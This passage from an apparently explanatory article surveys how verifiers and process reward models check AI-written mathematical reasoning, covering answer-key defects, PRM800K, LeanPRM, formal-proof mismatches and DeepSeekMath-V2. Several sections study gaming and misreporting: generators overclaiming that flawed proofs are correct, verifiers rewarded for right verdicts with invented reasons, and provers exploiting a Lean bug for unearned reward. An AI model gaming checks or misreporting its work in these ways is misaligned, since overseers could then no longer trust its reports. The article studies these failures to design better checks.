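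They also dropped 11 questions for reasons such as having more than one defensible answer. One question, on metal fatigue, required a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used one million would have lost the mark despite sound reasoning.

A larger audit found even more defects. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) began with 202 text-only physics questions from HLE. Physicists reviewed the 98 for which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had originally been graded wrong. In 86 of these, the question or the reference answer was defective. The model had made a real error in only eight, and in the other four the grader had rejected a correct answer.

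The 86 questions are 43% of the 202, a much higher rate than 16 in 99, partly because Ansari and colleagues also count ambiguous questions and missing assumptions. If Yeadon and colleagues' dropped questions are added to the 14 with corrected answers, 25 of their 90 main-study questions, or 28%, had some such problem. Both samples were selected, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark. The larger audit would also have missed any question on which the model's answer matched a wrong key, because the physicists reviewed only the model's apparent failures. A checker with the key would be most inclined to pass bad reasoning on those missed questions.

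A wrong answer key does similar damage in RLVR because the outcome reward goes to traces that reach the wrong answer. A sound trace that disagrees with the key will be penalised every time, unlike a trace with two cancelling errors.

### Testing a checker fairly

Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing a checker without giving it the answer, reporting its results separately for traces with right and wrong answers, and measuring whether it finds the correct step. They also suggest swapping the certified answer while keeping the same traces, which requires no new solutions or step labels. If the verdicts change a lot, the test is partly measuring agreement with the certified answer.

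It also helps to calculate the score of a program that compares only final answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), researchers added a false hint from a supposed Stanford professor to some questions and asked GPT-5.4 to detect when the hint had changed another model's answer. Given the trace and the correct answer, GPT-5.4 classified all 22 test cases correctly. But every changed case ended in the hinted answer and every control in the correct one, so a program that checked only the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22.

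In practice, a checker is often most useful when nobody has a trusted answer. DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, trains its proof verifier without one. A safety monitor may also have to intervene before a model has finished reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues simulated this by revealing traces to the checkers one step at a time. Average balanced accuracy was 0.614, slightly below the 0.637 for complete traces with no answer provided. The checkers correctly located the error in 19.6% of flawed traces, compared with 26.1% when they saw the complete traces.

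Part of this drop occurs because the checker makes many separate decisions, and false alarms accumulate over the steps as they do over IneqMath's judges. Fable 5 still passed 96.7% of the sound traces in this condition, while the weakest checker, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, passed 17.8%.

The study covers one subject and ordinary mistakes, so its detection rates don't carry over to a model that is trying to hide something. Such a model would have a reason to make its false step look convincing, whereas most of the 24 errors here were slips that didn't affect the answer. The swap experiment has stronger support than the result for those 24 traces because it uses more traces and its main comparison depends mostly on whether the final answer was right. The physicists and the debating models agreed on that 95.6% of the time.

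## LeanPRM: step labels from people, from answers and from a proof checker

The checkers in the physics study were general-purpose models following a prompt. A developer can also train a model to check reasoning, but this takes thousands of solutions with labels showing which steps are wrong. People can supply the labels, a program can infer them from final answers, or, as in LeanPRM, a proof checker can produce them. Each source produces typical labeling errors, which a model trained on the labels can learn.

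### Labels from people

The best-known human labels are in OpenAI's PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). "PRM" stands for process reward model. It covers about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 wrote for problems from MATH. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and made progress, neutral if it only lacked progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step.

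These labels aren't perfect. To join the main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Labellers also saw the correct final answer, which may have made them less suspicious of solutions that reached it. Few solutions did, because the researchers mostly chose ones with wrong answers that their current verifier rated highly. Each of those had to contain a mistake the verifier had missed. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions were correct. This selection improves a verifier efficiently but yields few examples of flawed traces with right answers.

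When the trained verifier chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, it picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, well ahead of majority voting and of a verifier trained on final answers. In a smaller experiment that suggests one reason, Lightman and colleagues trained small verifiers on identical solutions, with one label per solution. Labels from the large PRM800K verifier worked noticeably better than labels from an answer key. The researchers attribute this to the large verifier's ability to reject solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

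### Labels from final answers

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) takes them from "rollouts" instead. For each step, a model continues the solution from that point N times, and a program compares the resulting answers with the answer key:

soft label = (number of right answers) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one answer is right, otherwise 0

This measures whether a step can lead to the right answer, not whether it is true. In the pencil problem, where the answer is 33, eight continuations might go as follows:

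| Solution so far | What the continuations do | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 46 | Three correct the product and reach 33, five don't | 0.375 | 1 |
| 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 20 = 28 | One adds the 5 returned pencils, seven subtract them | 0.125 | 1 |

The false product gets a higher soft label than the true subtraction because the model often reaches the correct answer after the first but usually fails to after the second. Both steps get a hard label of good. Like an outcome reward, a rollout label can therefore credit flawed reasoning when the final answer is correct.

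More continuations can make the hard label worse. If a model recovers from a particular error 10% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. *Math-Shepherd* compared hard labels with manual ones on 160 steps from school word problems. Accuracy reached 86% with four continuations and then declined.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same model on labels from different sources. They tested each resulting verifier on the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench and on choosing among eight solutions to a problem.

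| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers when choosing among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

On ProcessBench, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier identifies the first wrong step and the share of sound solutions that it passes. The human labels give the highest F1 with the least data, but the comparison isn't fully controlled because PRM800K contains different solutions. The judge's labels and the second set of rollout labels do cover the same solutions.

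The last column shows results for final answers only, where the verifier trained on the larger set of rollouts does best. A developer who relied on that test would have chosen a verifier that is much worse at finding errors. None of the four verifiers was useful for choosing answers, since a simple majority vote got 66.2%.

Rollout labels can be improved. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which the rollouts and the judge agreed about the location of the error. That left about 40% of the data, and a verifier trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) adjust the labels for the ability of the model that writes the continuations. If the model solves a question 50% of the time from scratch and 40% of the time after a given step, they divide 0.4 by 0.5 and give the step a score of 0.8. A verifier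 trained on labels with this and other corrections did better than one trained on PRM800K, both on ProcessBench and at choosing answers.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) also work without an answer key. They train a verifier on the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step, considering many solutions together. On ProcessBench, the verifier was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same base model judging one solution at a time. But the labels still depend on a model's judgments, and there is no outside check for errors that the model consistently misses.

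### How LeanPRM labels a proof

Rollouts need a final answer to compare, and a proof doesn't have one. DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from experts' scores for whole proofs. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, instead get a label for every step from Lean, without human annotators. A Lean proof consists of commands, and Lean checks whether each one really does what the proof needs. One of the proofs in the dataset shows that 2t ≤ 1 + t² for every real number t:

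| Step | Prose | Lean command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (t − 1)² is at least 0 | `sq_nonneg`, a library fact about squares |
| 2 | (t − 1)² = t² − 2t + 1 | `ring`, which checks algebraic identities |
| 3 | So t² − 2t + 1 is at least 0 | `rw`, which substitutes step 2 into step 1 |
| 4 | So 2t ≤ 1 + t² | `linarith`, which combines linear inequalities |

If step 2 had contained the equation (t − 1)² = t² − t + 1, `ring` would have failed, and LeanPRM would have labelled step 1 correct and steps 2 to 4 incorrect.

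Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an earlier part. The model gets a theorem and writes the whole proof in a single attempt, pairing each prose step with a Lean step. It never sees Lean's response, because with feedback it would repair its mistakes or give up, and the researchers want to collect those mistakes. They also never ask for a wrong proof, so the errors are ones the model makes when attempting a correct proof.

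Lean then finds the first step that fails. A second model reads the error message, because a correct step can also fail if its Lean line is badly written. If only the syntax is wrong, the model can try once to fix it without changing the mathematics. If it attributes the error to the mathematics, it assigns the error to one of ten classes. It can also discard an attempt, for instance when the prose and the Lean code don't match.

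Bad mathematics is hard to distinguish from bad Lean. One attempt had to show that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever d divides n. It used the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but cited it in a form that Lean's library didn't accept. The second model labelled this a misapplied theorem. After an audit, the researchers removed this class and three similar ones because most of the steps in them were sound.

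LeanPRM labels every step after the first failure as incorrect. This is reasonable for a finished proof, because later steps may rest on the bad one. It fits a reasoning trace less well, since models often correct their own errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead give each step one probability of breaking a valid argument and another of repairing a broken one. Suppose an argument is valid until the line "48 − 20 = 18", which has an 80% chance of breaking it. The argument is then valid with probability 0.2. If the next line, "Wait, that's 28", has a 90% chance of repairing a broken argument and a 5% chance of breaking a valid one, the probability that the argument is valid rises to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.91. LeanPRM's rule would label both lines incorrect.

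The finished dataset has 152,005 labelled steps across 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of which contain an error. About 75% of the proofs from the harder of its two main theorem sources are wrong, compared with 6% from the easier one, so a verifier could predict many verdicts from the source alone. To prevent this, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues repeat the rarer kind of proof, correct or wrong, within each source until the training data has equal numbers of both.

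A filter also removes proofs in which the failing step contains a word, such as "unjustified", that identifies it as an error. The filter misses some cases. In one published training example, the text of the failing step describes it as "the weak point of this attempted construction".

### The verifier's reward

The verifier is a small Qwen3 model that sees the theorem and the prose steps but no Lean code. It writes some reasoning, labels every step and gives an overall verdict. GRPO then trains it with the reward

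r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

For a sound proof, R_step is 1 if the verifier labels every step correct, and 0 otherwise. For a flawed proof, R_step is R_c × R_i, where R_c is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect.

The paper's example is a proof with six steps, of which steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 has R_c = 1 and R_i = 1/2, so its reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Other responses to the same proof would earn the following:

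| Steps flagged | R_c | R_i | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reward multiplies the two shares, so a verifier gains little by flagging everything and nothing by accepting everything. But while the verifier must write some reasoning, its content doesn't affect the reward. A verifier that flags the right step for a bad reason gets the full reward, just as a model that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning does under outcome rewards.

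### How the trained verifiers compare

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on LeanPRM and another on PRM800K, with the same method and 500 updates each. They tested both on LeanPRM-Bench, a set of 200 held-out proofs, and on four outside benchmarks. One of these, *Hard2Verify* (2025), contains solutions by leading models to recent open-ended maths problems, which people spent more than 500 hours labelling.

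| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Four commercial models | 71.7–80.3 | 81.0–86.0 | 79.8–84.9 | 47.1–48.6 | 80.7–85.4 |

The LeanPRM-Bench score is the percentage of proofs on which the verifier gets every label right. Half of these proofs are sound, so a program that labelled every step as correct would score 50, slightly more than the untrained model. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench use balanced accuracy. The untrained model's 37.1 on Hard2Verify is worse than guessing, probably because unreadable responses count as wrong, so some of the improvement after training may be better formatting. Both trained verifiers had the chance to learn the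 format, so comparing them with each other is more informative.

The LeanPRM verifier does best on four of the five benchmarks, but it isn't clear that Lean's labels are the reason. PRM800K contains solutions to questions with short final answers, whereas LeanPRM consists of proofs, and training on proofs might help with other proofs regardless of how they are labeled. Settling this would require training a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a judge model, which the researchers haven't done.

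Training the model to solve problems didn't make it better at checking solutions. A third copy was trained on 19,200 problems with a reward for right answers. Its accuracy on similar problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its LeanPRM-Bench score stayed at 48.3 and its scores on the other four benchmarks fell.

The practical benefit is also smaller than one might expect from the table. Given sixteen proofs of an Olympiad-level problem, the LeanPRM verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for a random choice.

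### How often the labels are wrong

When Lean accepts a step, it has proved the formal version of that step, but a rejection shows only that this particular line of code doesn't work. LeanPRM's "correct" labels should therefore be more reliable than its "incorrect" ones, and an audit supports this. Before the researchers removed the four unreliable classes, Claude Opus 5 read 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only one of the 52 that LeanPRM had marked correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 marked incorrect.

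In a second audit, Opus 5 checked individual flagged steps. It judged 77% to 93% of them sound in the four classes that the researchers then removed. In each of the two largest classes they kept, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds on inequalities, it still judged 13 of 30 (43%) sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think that in these sound steps the second model mostly mistook faulty Lean code for mathematical errors.

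If that rate of 43% held for all 4,264 proofs marked as wrong, about 1,850 would have their first "incorrect" label on a sound step. This estimate is very rough because it comes from 60 steps in two classes, and Opus 5 judged them all. Claude models also wrote the proofs, so Opus 5 may overlook the same mistakes they did, in which case the labels are more accurate than the estimate suggests.

The labels in LeanPRM-Bench come from the same process. If the 43% applied to its 100 flawed proofs, a perfect checker would disagree with the labels on about 43 of them and score only 78.5, close to what the best commercial models score. Scores near or above this level could partly reflect an ability to predict where Lean code fails, so the four outside benchmarks are better evidence that the verifier has learned to check mathematics.

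ProcessBench is the one outside benchmark where LeanPRM training barely helped, raising the score from 74.3 to 74.9. The researchers attribute this mainly to a difference in rules. LeanPRM flags the first step that lacks adequate justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. During a longer training run, the number of flags that came too early by ProcessBench's standard rose from 158 to 236 and then 379. This fits their explanation, but training on labels that wrongly mark sound steps as errors would produce the same pattern.

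### Proofs that four models mislabel

Training a verifier on labels that mark sound steps as wrong would make it flag errors too early. Such labels may also explain some of the hardest cases in LeanPRM-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1) were all marked wrong on the same 26 of the 200 proofs. If their mistakes were independent, their average scores would predict fewer than one shared miss. The two published examples suggest that errors in the answer key account for part of this overlap. Some overlap would be expected anyway, because some proofs are harder for every model and three of the four models come from the same company.

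The first example concerns 1,985 different natural numbers with no prime factor above 23. The task is to show that the product of some four of them is a perfect fourth power. The proof sorts the numbers by whether each of the nine possible primes appears an even or odd number of times, which gives 2⁹ = 512 types. The product of two numbers of the same type is a square. Step 5 is the claim that two numbers must share a type as long as more than 512 remain, so repeatedly removing such pairs from n numbers gives at least (n − 512)/2 pairs.

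Lean failed on step 5, and the benchmark marks that step as wrong, but the step's prose argument is sound. The gap is in step 6, which identifies each pair by the square root of its product and assumes that different pairs have different roots. They may not. For example, 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both equal 16, so those pairs share the root 4. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made their first objection at step 6, which looks like the better answer, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake.

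The second example is a proof that stops after 19 steps without reaching its conclusion. All four models accepted every step, and they were wrong to accept the proof as a whole. However, the benchmark marks the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect, a convention that the models' instructions don't mention. To match the labels, the models would have had to reject step 19, which only introduces the letter S for a sum.

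The 26 proofs are therefore an upper limit on the errors these models share, and the real number could be much lower. Even so, proofs like the second one would have misled a developer who treated agreement among the four models as confirmation.

Checkers that work in different ways may complement each other better. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) rewrites a solution as a series of small changes, each with a stated justification, and has models check every change separately. This method was about as precise as having models judge the whole solution at once, but the overlap between the two methods' mistakes was only 0.14 to 0.36, where 1 means identical mistakes. On 95 proofs with planted errors, the step-by-step method caught 90.6% of hidden assumptions, compared with 62.5% for the whole-solution method. The two did equally well on arithmetic errors.

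### What a formal proof guarantees

LeanPRM uses Lean to label reasoning steps written in prose. If the whole argument is written in Lean, nobody has to trust a verifier's reading of prose. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, regardless of how the author found the proof.

This matters most when a proof is too long for people to check line by line. They still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, because the kernel can't check whether these match what the author meant.

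The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is the claim that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of 1/2. If a formal version mistakenly covered only numbers with a real part above 1, where the function has no zeros, Lean would accept a short proof that has no bearing on the hypothesis itself. Many mathematicians would notice the mistake in such a famous statement, but most formal statements get far less attention.

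Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mismatches in five Lean benchmarks. They ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems across 13 versions of these benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. Many are false alarms or repeat the same problem in another version, but 398 come with a mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Half of those 398 are in ProverBench and involve axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

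Some mismatches come from Lean's conventions. Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers and defines division by zero as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. Other errors are logical. One CombiBench problem was meant to specify that N was the smallest period of a sequence, but its wording also required that 0 not be a period. That requirement is impossible to satisfy, and Lean can prove anything from contradictory assumptions.

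Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe such a gap in Erdős problem 124. The AI prover Aristotle solved a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Deciding whether a mismatch matters also takes mathematical judgement. One of the audit's examples is a theorem about linear maps whose Lean version leaves out the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. The paper says the theorem needs this condition, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's library uses. The Lean version is therefore true and more general than the original.

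Defects in problem statements can raise or lower benchmark scores. On 20 problems with proven faults, two provers solved none. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, and provers' scores fell when the researchers used a corrected version of the benchmark ProofNet.

The software around the kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let the command `apply?` report success without a complete proof, and at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on that bug. A model in training gets the same reward for exploiting such a bug as for proving the theorem, so developers need to fix these bugs before they use the checker as a reward.

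Models can help people compare formal statements with the originals, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of the statements it flagged were real mismatches. A person still has to review each flagged statement and decide what it was meant to express.

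## DeepSeekMath-V2: training a proof checker and checking its work

Most proofs are written only in prose, which a kernel can't check. DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, both writes and checks proofs in prose. Shao and colleagues built it because rewarding correct final answers doesn't work for theorem proving. Models trained this way also often accept invalid proofs, even when the flaws are obvious.

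People can find faults in a proof without seeing a reference solution, and they have to when the problem is open. Shao and colleagues wanted to train a model to do the same. They assume that a proof is more likely to be valid if many attempts to find a fault have failed.

### A verifier that scores proofs

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds, and scores the proof 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap. A proof that cites a result from a paper must also prove that result to get full marks.

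The researchers collected 17,503 training problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website about contest mathematics. They favoured problems from olympiads and team selection tests, and recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs.

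If the experts gave a proof the score s and the verifier gives it s′, the verifier's reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

as long as the response follows the required format. A near miss earns half the reward, so a middling score is a good bet when the verifier is unsure. If 0 and 1 each have a 40% chance of being right and 0.5 has a 20% chance, answering 0.5 earns 0.6 on average and either extreme earns 0.5.

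### The right score for an invented fault

Here is a bad proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even: "Let the numbers be 2k + 1 and 2k + 1. Their sum is 4k + 2, which is even." It covers only the case where the two numbers are equal. Suppose the experts score it 0. A verifier that identifies this error and outputs 0 gets the full reward, but so does one that outputs 0 for the false reason that "4k + 2 is not always even". LeanPRM's reward has the same loophole.

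Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification, a second check that asks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier on those grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the faults are real but the score doesn't fit them, or if the wording is inaccurate. Otherwise it gets 1. The verifier's reward then becomes

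R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 for a correctly formatted response and 0 otherwise. For the odd-number proof, this gives:

| The verifier's analysis | Score given | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real fault | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the real fault and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds no fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

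The R_meta of 1 in the last row is deliberate. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. It can also give full marks to an analysis that names only one of three fatal errors. Meta-verification therefore checks for invented errors, while R_score covers missed ones.

With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before. Training had rewarded the verifier for analyses that the meta-verifier rated highly, so some of the rise in quality may come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

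*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent measure, based on experts' analysis of 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics. The experts marked the first fatal error in a proof and any smaller errors that are easy to repair. A judge model then compared each verifier's reasons with the experts' notes. Of the flawed proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3%, but only 55.1% with correct and complete reasons. The averages for eleven models were about 57% and 45%, so roughly a fifth of the correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

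Kong and colleagues also trained two verifiers, rewarding one for its verdict alone and the other for both its verdict and its reasons. The verifier rewarded for both caught 72.1% of flawed proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and there was almost no difference on sound proofs. Better reasons may lead to better verdicts, although DeepSeek saw no such gain and the test had only 94 proofs. Kong and colleagues' reward can also penalise a missed error, because the judge has the experts' notes. DeepSeek's meta-verifier needs no notes, so it can work on proofs that no expert has read.

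### A reward for honest self-assessment

The verifier's score serves as the reward for training a second model, the generator, to write proofs. This generator could repair a proof when the verifier pointed out the faults. But when it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct, even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

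R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is R_score × R_meta for the self-assessment, with the verifier's score in place of the experts'. If the model describes any faults it reports accurately, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | From the proof | From the self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
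| 0.5 (minor gaps) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (minor gaps) | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding a minor gap lowers the reward by only 0.12, but hiding a fatal flaw removes it entirely. A better proof still earns a higher reward than a worse one whose flaws are admitted.

Rewarding self-assessment also lets the model learn from problems it can't solve. Suppose all sixteen proofs in a group have a fatal flaw, and only four of the self-assessments report it. GRPO then reinforces those four responses. If the reward depended on the proof alone, all sixteen would get the same reward of zero.

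The self-assessment reward is slightly biased towards claiming success, however. A model that claims its proof is correct reports no faults, so its self-assessment passes meta-verification automatically, whereas a reported fault may turn out to be unfounded. Suppose a proof has a 45% chance of being correct and is otherwise fatally flawed, and the model would identify the real flaw 80% of the time. Claiming success earns an average of 0.24 × 0.45 = 0.108 from the self-assessment, slightly more than the 0.24 × 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.106 from reporting a flaw, even though the proof is probably wrong.

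The generator's prompt includes the scoring rules and the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" But training can penalize only the cheating that the verifier detects. A wrong proof earns the full 1.00 if the verifier accepts it and the generator's self-assessment also rates it correct. DeepSeek had avoided this risk in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training, but accepted it here and kept retraining the verifier.

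### Labels without people

Training ran in rounds. In each one, the researchers first trained the verifier, then used it as the starting point for the generator. The improved generator wrote proofs whose errors were harder to find, and these became training material for the next verifier once they had labels. At first, experts supplied the labels with the help of several verifier analyses per proof. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them:

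1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model writes m meta-checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives the meta-checks, it gets 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

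For example, with n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, two analyses might score a proof 0, one might score it 0.5 and five might score it 1. If the meta-checks confirm both zeros, the label is 0. If they reject all three critical analyses, the label is 1. If they confirm only one zero, or only the 0.5, the proof gets no automatic label.

Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figure. The low scores are probably more reliable, because several checks confirmed a specific fault behind each one. A label of 1 means only that the model found no fault it could confirm. If DeepSeek's verifier always misses a certain kind of error, proofs with that error get a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept them. LeanPRM has the opposite weakness, with reliable "correct" labels and doubtful "incorrect" ones.

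Choosing difficult proofs to label can also unbalance the labels. Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which repeated checks disagreed and had experts label them. Most were flawed, and a verifier trained on the larger set became too strict, passing 56.8% of sound proofs, down from 66.1%. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs raised the share of sound proofs the verifier passed to 81.4%.

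### The arithmetic of 64 checks

For the hardest contest problems, DeepSeek used its final proof generator to both write and check proofs. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 checks before any revision. In each round of revision, it kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, paired each with eight analyses, favoring those that reported problems, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

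Repeating a check helps a great deal if the results are independent. An error that one check catches only 5% of the time gets past all 64 with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. But false alarms accumulate as well:

| Number of checks | Chance of catching an error, at 5% per check | Chance that a sound proof passes every check, at 2% false alarms | The same, at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
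| 1 | 5% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 34% | 85% | 99% |
| 64 | 96% | 27% | 94% |

For a sound proof to have a 90% chance of passing all 64 checks, the false-alarm rate must be below about 0.16%. If meta-verification threw out 80% of false alarms, a 2% false-alarm rate would fall to 0.4%, and 77% of sound proofs would pass. DeepSeek uses meta-verification this way when it labels proofs, but not in the search, which requires 64 clean verdicts.

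A large search can tolerate false alarms because only one sound proof has to pass. If ten proofs were sound and each had a 27% chance of passing, at least one would pass 96% of the time. But a large search also gives flawed proofs more chances to pass. Each round can produce 512 revised proofs, and if 100 of them contained an error that each check had a 5% chance of catching, about four would pass every check. Revision makes this worse because it removes only the faults that the verifier reports.

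All these figures assume the checks are independent, which is doubtful when one model reads the same proof 64 times with the same instructions and only the random sampling of its words differs. Suppose a single check has a 10% chance of catching each error in one half of all errors, and no chance of catching any in the other half. A single check still catches 5% of errors on average, but 64 checks catch only 50% instead of 96%. Switching between models may not fully solve this, since they can also miss the same errors.

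Kong and colleagues' results show how large the dependence can be. Their verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable:

| | Single reading | Eight readings, if independent | Eight readings, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proofs passed | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |
| Flawed proofs caught | 77.0% | nearly 100% | 85.0% |

The extra readings mostly repeated the first verdict. With eight readings, the checker wrongly rejected very few sound proofs, but it still missed about two-thirds of the flawed proofs that it misses with a single reading.

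Requiring unanimity to accept a proof is still better than taking a majority vote. If each reading has a 40% chance of catching an error, a majority of nine readings will catch it only 27% of the time, but at least one will catch it 99% of the time. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared the two rules on solutions to Olympiad-level problems. Adding more readings barely changed the results under majority voting, but steadily improved them when a single reading that found an error was enough to reject a proof.

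Huang and colleagues also found that extra readings are more useful when they focus on parts of the proof instead of repeating the same task. Their method checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 solutions, up to seven such readings by GPT-5-mini caught about 82% of the flawed ones, compared with 66% for one ordinary reading. However, they also passed fewer of the sound solutions, 85% instead of 92%.

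Some of that fall comes from mistakes by the human graders. The researchers reviewed 20 of GPT-5's supposed false alarms and found that nine identified critical errors the graders had missed, nine concerned minor errors, and two were baseless. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless. Kong and colleagues' experts judged the strong models less favourably. They found that almost all of GPT-5.5's 95 false alarms penalised things like conventional omissions or harmless notation. A verifier whose standard is too strict will apply that standard in every reading.

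### What experts graded and what the verifier graded

DeepSeek's main results come from experts, who read the highest-scoring proof of each contest problem. Other results come from the system's own verifier.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduate contest) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Experts |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Five of six problems solved | Experts |
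| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Four of six solved, partial credit on a fifth | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's gold-medal system on the basic half, slightly behind on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of China's national league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's verifier, majority of 8 analyses |
| 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist | Proofs improved with repeated revision | DeepSeek's verifier, majority of 32 analyses |

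The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is the weakest evidence among these results. DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to score well with this verifier and the other models weren't, so its lead may partly reflect a closer fit to how the verifier scores proofs.

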